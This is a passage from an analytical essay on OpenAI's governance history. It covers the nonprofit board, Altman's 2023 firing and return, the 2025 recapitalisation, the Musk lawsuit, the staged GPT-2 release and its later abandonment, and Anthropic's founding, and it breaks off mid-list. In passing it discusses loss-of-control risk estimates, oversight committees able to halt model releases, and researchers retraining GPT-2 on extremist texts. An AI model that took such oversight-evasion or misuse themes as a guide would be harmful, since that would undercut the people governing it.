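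In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it was committed to its mission "legally and personally" but might "update our implementation as the world changes". It also said it was developing new AI technologies, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. Fifteen months later it was selling access to GPT-3, so a board meant to oversee a research lab became responsible for a business with customers.

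### What the board knew

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, but it got no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Fletcher School. Microsoft reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder. On paper, the nonprofit's directors could overrule Microsoft whenever the mission required.

They could do so only if they knew what the company was doing. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on the board until November 2023, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said in a video deposition that Daily Journal reported. The managers had expected little of ChatGPT, which ran on a model the company already had. But it became OpenAI's most important product, and the board had no chance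 to consider beforehand how its release might affect the race with Google.

### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two and a half years later, several of the people involved explained under oath why the board had said this.

Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he considered Altman's dishonesty, and his document ran to 52 pages, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had discussed removing Altman with Murati, the chief technology officer, "for a long time", and testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. Murati said she was concerned that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". In recorded testimony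 covered in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she also said he had at times deceived her.

Toner and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, gave similar evidence. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley had been "cautiously optimistic" when she joined the board in November 2018. It also reported that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he agreed with these four witnesses that he had misled people, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree.

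None of the four is neutral. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned, and Sutskever and Murati have since founded their own AI companies. Still, two executives and two outside directors described much the same behaviour, and Sutskever compiled his document before there was any lawsuit it could help. Their complaint was mainly about honesty, so the dismissal was closer to a test of whether the board could replace a chief executive it no longer trusted to tell it about an unsafe model, and did not test whether the board could stop one.

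### Why the dismissal did not last

OpenAI's board was able to fire Altman without anyone's permission. While he was trying to return, he asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she texted back, "Sam this is very bad" (trial evidence quoted in Fortune, 2026). But more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit and follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and he got his job back five days after he was fired.

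The nonprofit controlled a company whose value lay mostly in its researchers, its computing power and its prospects of raising more money. The researchers could resign, and Microsoft, which supplied the computing power and already had a licence to the technology, could have hired them to continue working on it. If the directors had held firm, they might have kept full legal control of the company but lost almost all its staff.

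The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft made even the board's most drastic option, letting the company fail, look bad for safety. A safety-minded nonprofit should in principle be willing to let its company fail, but the researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, under ordinary shareholders and without a nonprofit above them. Sutskever feared that the company would collapse and voted to reinstate Altman, according to Arise News.

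The 2019 rules restricted how directors with a financial stake could vote, but they could not stop employees and investors with a stake from leaving. OpenAI had given its staff startup-style equity, so most of the people whose cooperation the board needed stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

Money was probably not the staff's only motive. Many of them liked Altman, and the board told them very little about why it had fired him. If the directors had shown them the substance of Sutskever's 52 pages, more might have been willing to stay. The episode shows that a board in this position has to persuade its staff as well as outvote its chief executive, which is harder than the task OpenAI's lawyers set out in 2019.

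### From overseer to shareholder

In 2019, OpenAI told investors that it needed capital and had therefore created a company for the nonprofit to control. In December 2024 it again said it needed capital, but proposed to end that control. Under the new plan, a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the April 2025 open letter, has pointed out that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

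OpenAI argued that it "must" restructure so that the company's success could leave the nonprofit "well funded, better sustained, and in a stronger position for the mission", as quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. It also wrote that investors providing this much money needed conventional shares.

In this argument, the nonprofit's role changed from controlling the company to owning a minority of its shares and paying for health research. While the nonprofit was in charge, it could make the company wait or decide not to build something. As a minority shareholder it could still do much good, but however large its endowment, it could not delay a model, so it would have lost the power that made the structure a safety measure.

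In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) defended its history by citing its charter, which commits it to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. This is the familiar argument that influence requires money. Yet Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The Mendocino Voice reported that a trial witness named Campbell agreed that commercial products needed enormous computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

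SoftBank's approval of a $22.5 billion investment reportedly depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers later told a jury that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported. These reasons concern money and competition, and nobody at OpenAI named anything the company had learned about AI safety that made nonprofit control a worse idea in 2024 than in 2019.

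### The attorneys general step in

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the planned conversion but before OpenAI published its proposal. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in the state where OpenAI operates.

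On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings attributes the retreat to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. She had an obvious interest in taking credit, but Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, partly confirmed her account in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), where he wrote that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of its discussions with the two offices. Former employees, charities and Musk were also pressing OpenAI, so it isn't possible to say exactly how much each contributed to the decision.

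The timing fits the commercial explanation better than the learning one. OpenAI proposed giving up nonprofit control when investors wanted conventional shares, and kept it after objections from officials who could challenge the deal in court.

### Who owns what since October 2025

OpenAI completed the revised deal, which it called a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the capped-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth roughly $500 billion. New share issues have since diluted the Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes, and by 2026 the Foundation held about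 22.5%.

| Safeguard in 2019 | Position since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit board controls the company | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Investors' returns capped, excess to the nonprofit | No caps; everyone holds ordinary stock, and the Foundation has a warrant for more |
| Duty to the charter before investors' returns | Directors may consider only the mission on safety and security; elsewhere they also weigh other interests |
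| Only a minority of directors may hold stakes | A majority of the company's directors must be independent |

Replacing the caps with a 26% stake gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI does moderately well, but much less if OpenAI creates the vast wealth that its founders imagined and the caps were designed to spread. Suppose the caps added up to $250 billion. If OpenAI eventually had $1 trillion to share out, the nonprofit would have received $750 billion under the old rules but would get $260 billion now. If OpenAI had $300 billion to share out, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion under the old rules and would get $78 billion now. The two arrangements break even at about $338 billion. This comparison is rough because OpenAI has not published the total of the caps and the sums ignore later dilution.

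The warrant gives some of this back by granting the Foundation additional stock if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The amount grows as the price rises further. If the number of shares stayed the same, OpenAI would have to be worth more than $5 trillion to pass that threshold. Taylor defends the exchange by arguing that the Foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and he announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited decades to receive any excess profit, or never received any.

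The new deal also gave Microsoft more security. Its earlier licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when the company had reached it. That decision could have cut OpenAI's largest investor off from the most powerful models. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft now keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including AGI models, and that an independent panel verifies any claim that AGI has arrived. The board therefore no longer makes that decision. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide cloud computing, although Transformer reported that OpenAI had committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

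### A narrower duty with firmer backing

The company's old operating agreement, quoted in Not For Private Gain, put its duty to the mission and the charter ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". That priority applied to every decision, whereas the states secured a similar rule only for safety and security. Not For Private Gain welcomed the rule but regretted that it does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI's lobbying on the rules for AI companies could matter a great deal for safety, even if it involves no single model.

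In exchange, the duty became harder for OpenAI to drop. The old duty was in a private agreement between OpenAI and its investors, while the new one is in the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI also promised it to the California Attorney General in a signed agreement, and disputes over that agreement go to a San Francisco court. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must report publicly on progress toward its mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

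Nonprofit control rests on a special class of shares that the Foundation's board can give up. The board must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's control or mission. The state could object or go to court in that time, but the agreement doesn't give it a veto. So if a future board decided that nonprofit control was no longer worth having, as the board of December 2024 apparently did, the attorneys general would have to oppose the change again.

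### How "safely" left the tax returns

American nonprofits state their mission in a yearly tax return, and OpenAI has rewritten its statement several times since it stopped saying that it wanted to share its plans openly. Willison's comparison shows that in its returns for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2024 return, OpenAI shortened this to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

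The omission of "safely" from the tax return attracted the most attention, but it is weak evidence of a change in policy. The shorter sentence closely follows the purpose stated in OpenAI's certificate since about 2020, so someone may have copied the legal wording. OpenAI also accepted binding safety conditions from two states in 2025, when it would have completed the return.

The tax return's other deletion, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," is more informative. The phrase went back, in substance, to the 2015 announcement, but by 2024 it was already untrue because OpenAI had investors who expected a return and was trying to offer them ordinary shares.

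### What the court decided

Musk's lawsuit could have undone much of this. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted the court to remove Altman from the board, end OpenAI's for-profit status, and award damages that he said should go to OpenAI's charity. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, the jury considered claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

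The jury in Musk's case against OpenAI never decided whether anyone had broken a promise. The first question on the verdict form was about timing, and the nine jurors stopped there, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk occurred before 5 August 2021 on the first count, 5 August 2022 on the second and 14 November 2021 on the third, The American Bazaar reported. Musk filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, exactly three years after the first date and two years after the second.

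On 18 May 2026 the jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the finding and dismissed the claims the same day, OPB reported. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" that the suit was late and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Her remark did not address whether OpenAI had kept its word.

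Musk responded that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when they did it. No judge or jury has found that they did. The finding that Musk sued too late did not clear OpenAI either, because it did not settle whether his claims were valid. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. If he won on timing, a judge or jury would still have to decide the claims themselves.

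### Almost the same people on both boards

Supporters of the 2025 deal point to what the Foundation kept. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, praised a solution that left a nonprofit in control while giving the company "the flexibility it needs to compete" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). California Attorney General Bonta said his office had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and put safety first (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The Foundation did far better under the deal than it would have under the December 2024 plan.

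The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls this control "illusory" because he sees no sign that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the company. The board did try in November 2023, if honesty towards directors counts as one of those values. But the attempt failed within five days, which supports his view almost as well as if the board had never tried.

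The membership of the boards strengthens his criticism. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board as a nonvoting observer. OpenAI says that the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Directors who sit on both boards should, at least, learn about the company's major products before the public does. But they would be poor judges of a plan they had already approved as company directors. California requires them to take annual training on the duties they owe to each board, which suggests that the state also saw this problem.

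Delaware and California both asked for a little more separation between the boards within a year. Delaware wanted at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board. California's slightly stricter version required one of the directors then serving, other than Kolter, to sit only on the Foundation's board.

In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, to the nonprofit board and its safety committee. If he stays off the company's board, he would satisfy Delaware's condition, but not obviously California's, since he was not a director when OpenAI signed the agreement.

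Christiano's appointment gives the committee a member who is likely to take its work seriously. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that he wanted the world to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

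His main fear is that AI systems doing AI research inside a lab could rapidly build stronger ones before anyone releases them. Halting a release is the strongest measure that the states' terms explicitly allow the committee to order. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, and OpenAI promised it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety, so it can probably demand a pause in training. If it did so against management's wishes, it would still need the staff to comply, and they would be as free to leave as they were in November 2023.

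## Staged release: did evidence or products end it?

OpenAI has carried out one complete staged release of a language model, GPT-2, which it published in four steps between February and November 2019. It thought the method had worked. In August 2019, it predicted that staged release, combined with lending models to outside researchers, was likely to be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". Ten months later it began selling access to GPT-3 without releasing the weights. The GPT-2 results can't explain why OpenAI stopped, so the reason must be either something it learned afterwards or the fact that it now had a product to sell.

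### Four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. On 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI announced that it had trained a version with about 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers) and would not release it. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It released a much smaller version instead and called the decision an experiment, adding that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

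In February, OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months, and did not promise to release the larger versions. The term "staged release" first appears in an update that OpenAI added to the announcement in May, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revised stance. However, OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), presents the staged process as if OpenAI had chosen it from the start.

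| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Main measurements published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Scores on standard language tests; on familiar topics, about half the samples were reasonable |
| May | 355 million | 23% | A simple detector caught text from the smallest model with 88% accuracy and from the largest with 74% |
| August | 774 million | 50% | In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real ones |
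| November | 1,558 million | 100% | Credibility scores for three sizes; a better detector; tests with extremist texts |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later corrected them.)

In May, OpenAI judged the second model riskier than the first but much less risky than the largest, and thought many others could already train a model like it. It gave four research groups access to the unreleased models. Cornell studied whether readers believed the models' text, the Middlebury Institute studied extremist uses, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection.

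### The five closing findings

In November, OpenAI reported five findings from the nine-month staged release: people found GPT-2's text convincing, extremists could adapt the model, detection was difficult, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and the field needed standards for studying bias.

The first finding came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who worked with Cornell. They had each of the three larger models write 300 continuations of the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between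 the top two was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model.

But a propagandist who can choose among outputs cares more about the best ones than the average. Kreps and McCain found that the full model's advantage was mainly in its best outputs. Nineteen of the full model's 200 readers gave it perfect marks, compared with 14 for the next size down. Kreps and McCain also expected the difference in averages to become statistically significant with more readers. So their study was better evidence about automated spam than about a careful disinformation campaign.

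Middlebury's researchers retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist. They then prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The outputs mostly matched the ideology and used its vocabulary, though the white supremacist model's text at one point advocated destroying Christianity before returning to its usual theme. An existing detector missed most of the retrained models' text, but it almost never labeled human writing as machine-generated, so even a few positive results from one account could justify suspicion.

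OpenAI's detector was about 95% accurate on text from the full GPT-2 model, but at that rate most of the posts it flags can be human-written if machine-written posts are rare. If GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a website's million posts and the detector got 5% of each kind wrong, it would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag only 990. OpenAI had written in August that a working system would probably need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy. The detector also needed about 70 words of text to pass 90% accuracy, and many social media posts are shorter than that.

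OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly without much technical understanding. They attributed this discussion, which had died down by mid-May, to press coverage. OpenAI later saw some discussion of spam and phishing but no code for either.

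In its fifth finding, OpenAI mostly admitted that nobody knew how to measure bias well. It read at least 100 outputs for each prompt and found, for example, that GPT-2 tended to describe criminals as men and to associate "God" with Christianity. The two largest models did not differ significantly in gender, racial or religious bias, so these tests gave no particular reason to withhold the largest.

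### Could any result have stopped the release?

OpenAI proceeded with each step of the release, even when the evidence favored caution. In August, it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post that said research on credibility had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the smaller model changed its mind. It went ahead with that plan even though Middlebury showed that extremists could adapt the model and the detector fell well short of OpenAI's own standard.

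OpenAI also had reasons to release the full model, including the small gain in the credibility of its text, the useful applications OpenAI had seen and the lack of visible misuse. But it had not said in advance what result would make it stop, so an outsider can't tell whether the evidence determined its decision. One of its stated reasons for completing the release had little to do with GPT-2's risks. Although other labs had released larger models since August, OpenAI said it continued in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

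The lack of observed misuse has at least three explanations. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, since reliably producing convincing messages still took a lot of human supervision. OpenAI may also have missed misuse by looking on public forums, where a competent intelligence service would not discuss its plans. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Or the delay may have worked, by keeping the best model away from people who lost interest once news coverage declined.

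These explanations support different policies. If the model was too weak to do much harm, the next one might still need a staged release, while if the delay prevented misuse, OpenAI should have repeated it. The staged release could not show which explanation was right because OpenAI had not released a comparable model all at once. OpenAI also published its misuse finding on the day it released the full model, so the finding could not cover what people did with the model after that. Another year of monitoring after the full release would have been more informative than the nine months before it.

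OpenAI also controlled most of the evidence. It chose the partners, who had to send it any paper 30 days before submission and get its written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors could report unflattering results without fear of losing that access. Middlebury's results suggest that OpenAI did not suppress bad news, but a lab with a product to protect might be less willing to let partners publish it.

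### The copies

Delaying a model's release only works while nobody else publishes an equivalent one. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. None of them had yet published a copy of the full model.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced on Twitter that he had replicated GPT-2 and would release his version in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. His model may not have been much of a threat. He admitted in *Addendum* that he had let test material mix with his training data and that his published measurements were inaccurate.

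Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish their replica of GPT-2 that August. They and their colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they had no previous experience with language models and had used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google supplied. They rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and their model performed similarly to GPT-2 on most tests. They argued that withholding the model protected nobody because so many people could replicate it, and that researchers needed large models to detect fake text.

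For roughly the last ten weeks of the experiment, then, OpenAI was withholding a model similar to one people could already download. In February it had written that others could reproduce its results, and that it hoped only to gain time and limit how many did so at first. It gained about six months, and it persuaded Leahy. But a lab has to persuade everyone who can build a copy, and OpenAI failed to persuade Gokaslan and Cohen. They said they had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions, without success.

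### A publicity stunt or a practice run?

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) described the theory that OpenAI had withheld the model because journalists like stories about dangerous AI, and such stories would make its safety work look more valuable. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* accused the company of manipulating the press, "whether intentional or not", by mixing news about one model with warnings about text generators in general.

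OpenAI had a press strategy. On the day of the announcement, its policy director, Jack Clark, compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the lawn. Most manufacturers would not lead their publicity with the leak, he told 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, but "that's sort of what we did here". He hoped that giving journalists a risk they thought they had neglected would lead to a better discussion. OpenAI also stood to gain from the attention, because it created its capped-profit company a month later and took Microsoft's first billion dollars in July. But a publicity stunt would have been over by March, and would not have required months of negotiation with universities or a detector, which worked less well than OpenAI wanted.

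Other critics worried about research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that Google had fully released its language model, BERT, a few months earlier and researchers had already built a great deal on it. EFF argued that a respected lab endangered this openness by abandoning it unilaterally when few organisations could afford to train large models. An open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, predicted that people would learn to distrust text as they had learned to distrust photographs. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed countermeasures more than it slowed copying. But according to CSET, people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms, even if this particular model was not very dangerous.

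Clark replied that the field needed practice. He told MIT Technology Review that if researchers ever build AGI, they will need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that where there are none, somebody has to create them. This is a good answer to the complaint that GPT-2 was harmless, since people normally practice for emergencies before they happen. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging was not very useful for a model that was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent.

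Other labs followed OpenAI's example for a while. The Allen Institute for AI released its fake-news model Grover in stages, and the startup Hugging Face kept some models private. However, practising staged release with GPT-2 was only worthwhile if labs also used it when the danger was greater, and OpenAI's next language model was more than a hundred times larger.

### From stages to launches

With GPT-3, OpenAI gradually gave more groups of users access instead of publishing larger and larger models. It started a private beta in June 2020 and ended the waiting list in November 2021, saying that its progress on safeguards had made this possible. That explanation was reasonable, since OpenAI could cut off abusers, but it also had competitors by then. In June 2021, EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy had co-founded after giving up his own release, had published the weights of a smaller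 model. In August, the Israeli company AI21 Labs had opened a model of about GPT-3's size to the public.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2, its text-to-image model, in much the same way. It announced the model in April 2022 with access for a small group of testers, began inviting a million people from its waiting list in July, and opened it to everyone at the end of September. OpenAI said it had used what it learned from early users to improve its filters. Stability AI had also planned a staged release for its image model, Stable Diffusion, offering it online before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that someone leaked the weights 12 days after the online version appeared. OpenAI dropped its waiting list about five weeks after Stability AI officially published the weights. By then, restricting access to DALL-E 2 did much less to prevent fake images, and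 it sent customers elsewhere.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, free and without a waiting list, calling it a research preview and asking users for feedback. Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023) that OpenAI's leaders had feared a rival would release a chatbot first, and thought that launching an older model would help them improve GPT-4. If he was right, both competition and the wish to learn favored the launch. OpenAI had some reason to think the risk was small, since customers could already use similar models through the API. In 2025 OpenAI called the launch "a Rorschach test", because people who expected AI to advance in a sudden jump saw harm in it, while people who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

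GPT-4's delayed release is the best evidence of caution from these years. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of testing and safety work with help from over 50 outside experts. For part of that time, OpenAI had no product as strong as the model it was holding back, so this may be an example of the commercially costly caution before 2025 that the learning view depends on. The evidence is mixed, though, because OpenAI also used those months to make the model more useful, and Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing chatbot in February, five weeks before OpenAI published its safety assessment.

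That assessment, the GPT-4 system card, reports that OpenAI asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race between labs, and they predicted that waiting another six months would slow it down. Anthropic released its Claude chatbot on the same day OpenAI launched GPT-4, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, a week later. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the forecast, but it had evidence for a longer delay and decided against one.

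Even the months OpenAI did spend could not reveal everything GPT-4 could do. In a passage from Willison's collection *4 items tagged “jackclark”*, Clark, who had by then co-founded Anthropic, wrote that nobody at OpenAI or its partners had "a clue" how far the model's abilities extended. He was a competitor, but OpenAI has made the same point.

OpenAI was much less patient by May 2024, when it launched GPT-4o, a model that can work with speech and images, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) that the company had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. GPT-4o was a smaller advance than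 GPT-4 and may have needed less testing, but if OpenAI set the launch date before the tests, the results were unlikely to change it.

OpenAI still staged some releases. It demonstrated GPT-4o's new voice mode in May 2024 but postponed the release, partly to improve how the model refused certain requests, and then offered it to a small group of subscribers before the rest. Anthropic also returned to restricted releases in 2026. So nobody had shown that staging was useless. But as rivals appeared and the product became more valuable, OpenAI did give up the rule that its strongest language model should reach the public slowly.

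### The dispute of March 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI explained its caution over GPT-2 as practice for a sudden jump to AGI, which it no longer expected.

Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected within days. He wrote on X that the release had been "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He also thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would justify caution, as Nolan reported. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

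The 2019 texts support Brundage on how AGI was expected to arrive. The February announcement lists ways people might misuse a text generator and does not mention a sudden jump to AGI. OpenAI wrote there that its security concerns "may grow over time", which sounds more like gradual progress. Brundage's own remarks from that time also support him, and he could not have tailored them to an argument six years later. In an interview with 80,000 Hours on the day of the announcement, he criticised the idea that AI would not matter much "until it suddenly is a huge deal" and said the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world".

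Clark did describe GPT-2 as practice for AGI, but his remark supports only half of OpenAI's account, because practice is useful whether AGI arrives suddenly or slowly. Some of the seven people who wrote the announcement may privately have expected AGI to arrive suddenly. Sutskever, one of the seven, had taken the argument about a hard takeoff seriously in 2016. If that belief shaped the decision, it does not appear in the documents OpenAI published at the time.

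Brundage's other claim, that the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with the current policy, is too strong. OpenAI did not announce a series of releases in February, so the plan he described took shape over the following months. That plan also held models back by default. In May 2019 OpenAI hoped that research would "give us the confidence to publish larger models", which means that it would not release a model until it had reasons to, whereas iterative deployment releases a model unless there is a reason to hold it back. If Brundage is right that the burden of proof has moved, the two policies can't be entirely consistent.

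His warning about that burden is fair to the passage on GPT-2 but less fair to the whole document, where OpenAI also promises to start on safeguards before a risk has fully developed. Robert Trager of Oxford raised a more practical problem, telling Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a lab releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's next systems would be so similar to its last ones. The release of GPT-2 in four sizes came closer to his description than most of OpenAI's later launches did.

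Brundage was defending his own work, and he acknowledged in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had tried to be impartial while working in the industry but was sure there had been some bias. Clark has been more critical of the thinking behind the release. Looking back in 2024, he wrote that people who forecast AI's risks have "a poor record" of judging the timing, scale and severity of harms. Willison (2024) quotes him in *GPT-2 five years later* and adds that anyone could by then train a GPT-2-class model for about $20. Clark's admission supports OpenAI's view that the fears of 2019 were premature. It doesn't show that checking was a mistake, because OpenAI could not have known how the checks would turn out, and it gave up little by delaying when it had nothing to sell.

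### Records that would settle it

Dates would be the most useful evidence. For each launch from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, OpenAI's internal calendars should show when it chose the release date, when safety tests began and ended, and whether anyone running them could postpone the launch. If the tests usually came first and sometimes changed the date, OpenAI was basing its schedule on evidence. It was responding to competition if managers chose the date after hearing about a rival's plans and the tests had to fit into the time left.

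OpenAI could also publish any release criteria it wrote before each launch, with a list of the models it delayed, changed or cancelled because of a test. It would help to know which findings from Middlebury or Cornell would have led OpenAI to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The messages in which OpenAI's leaders decided to launch ChatGPT should show whether they mainly expected to learn from the release or to get ahead of a competitor, and what they planned to do if the results were bad.

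## Anthropic: revisions by a lab founded on safety

The people who founded Anthropic in 2021 had worked at OpenAI while it revised its promises. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in 2020 because he thought the company paid too little attention to safety, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. His sister Daniela and five other colleagues joined him. The founders did not promise to publish their research or to work without profit, so they had fewer commitments to revise later. They argued that people who took the danger seriously would build the same technology more carefully.

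Amodei had already acted on this concern at OpenAI, according to a profile in The Information that 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) translates into Chinese. While OpenAI still encouraged its staff to share their research, he pushed for reviews of information that might be dangerous to publish and kept much of his team's code private. Before OpenAI started training GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might reach AGI, which delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months. The worry proved mistaken, but if the profile is right, this is an early case of a safety concern setting OpenAI back. Several of Anthropic's future founders then led the training of GPT-3.

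### The argument for building it anyway

In March 2023 Anthropic explained why people who fear powerful AI should build it. The argument in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and in Amodei's later essays has roughly four premises:

1. Very capable AI is probably coming soon, and if careful developers stay out, others will build it.
2. Much of the most important safety research needs the most capable models.
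3. Researchers can do that work properly only inside a lab that trains such models.
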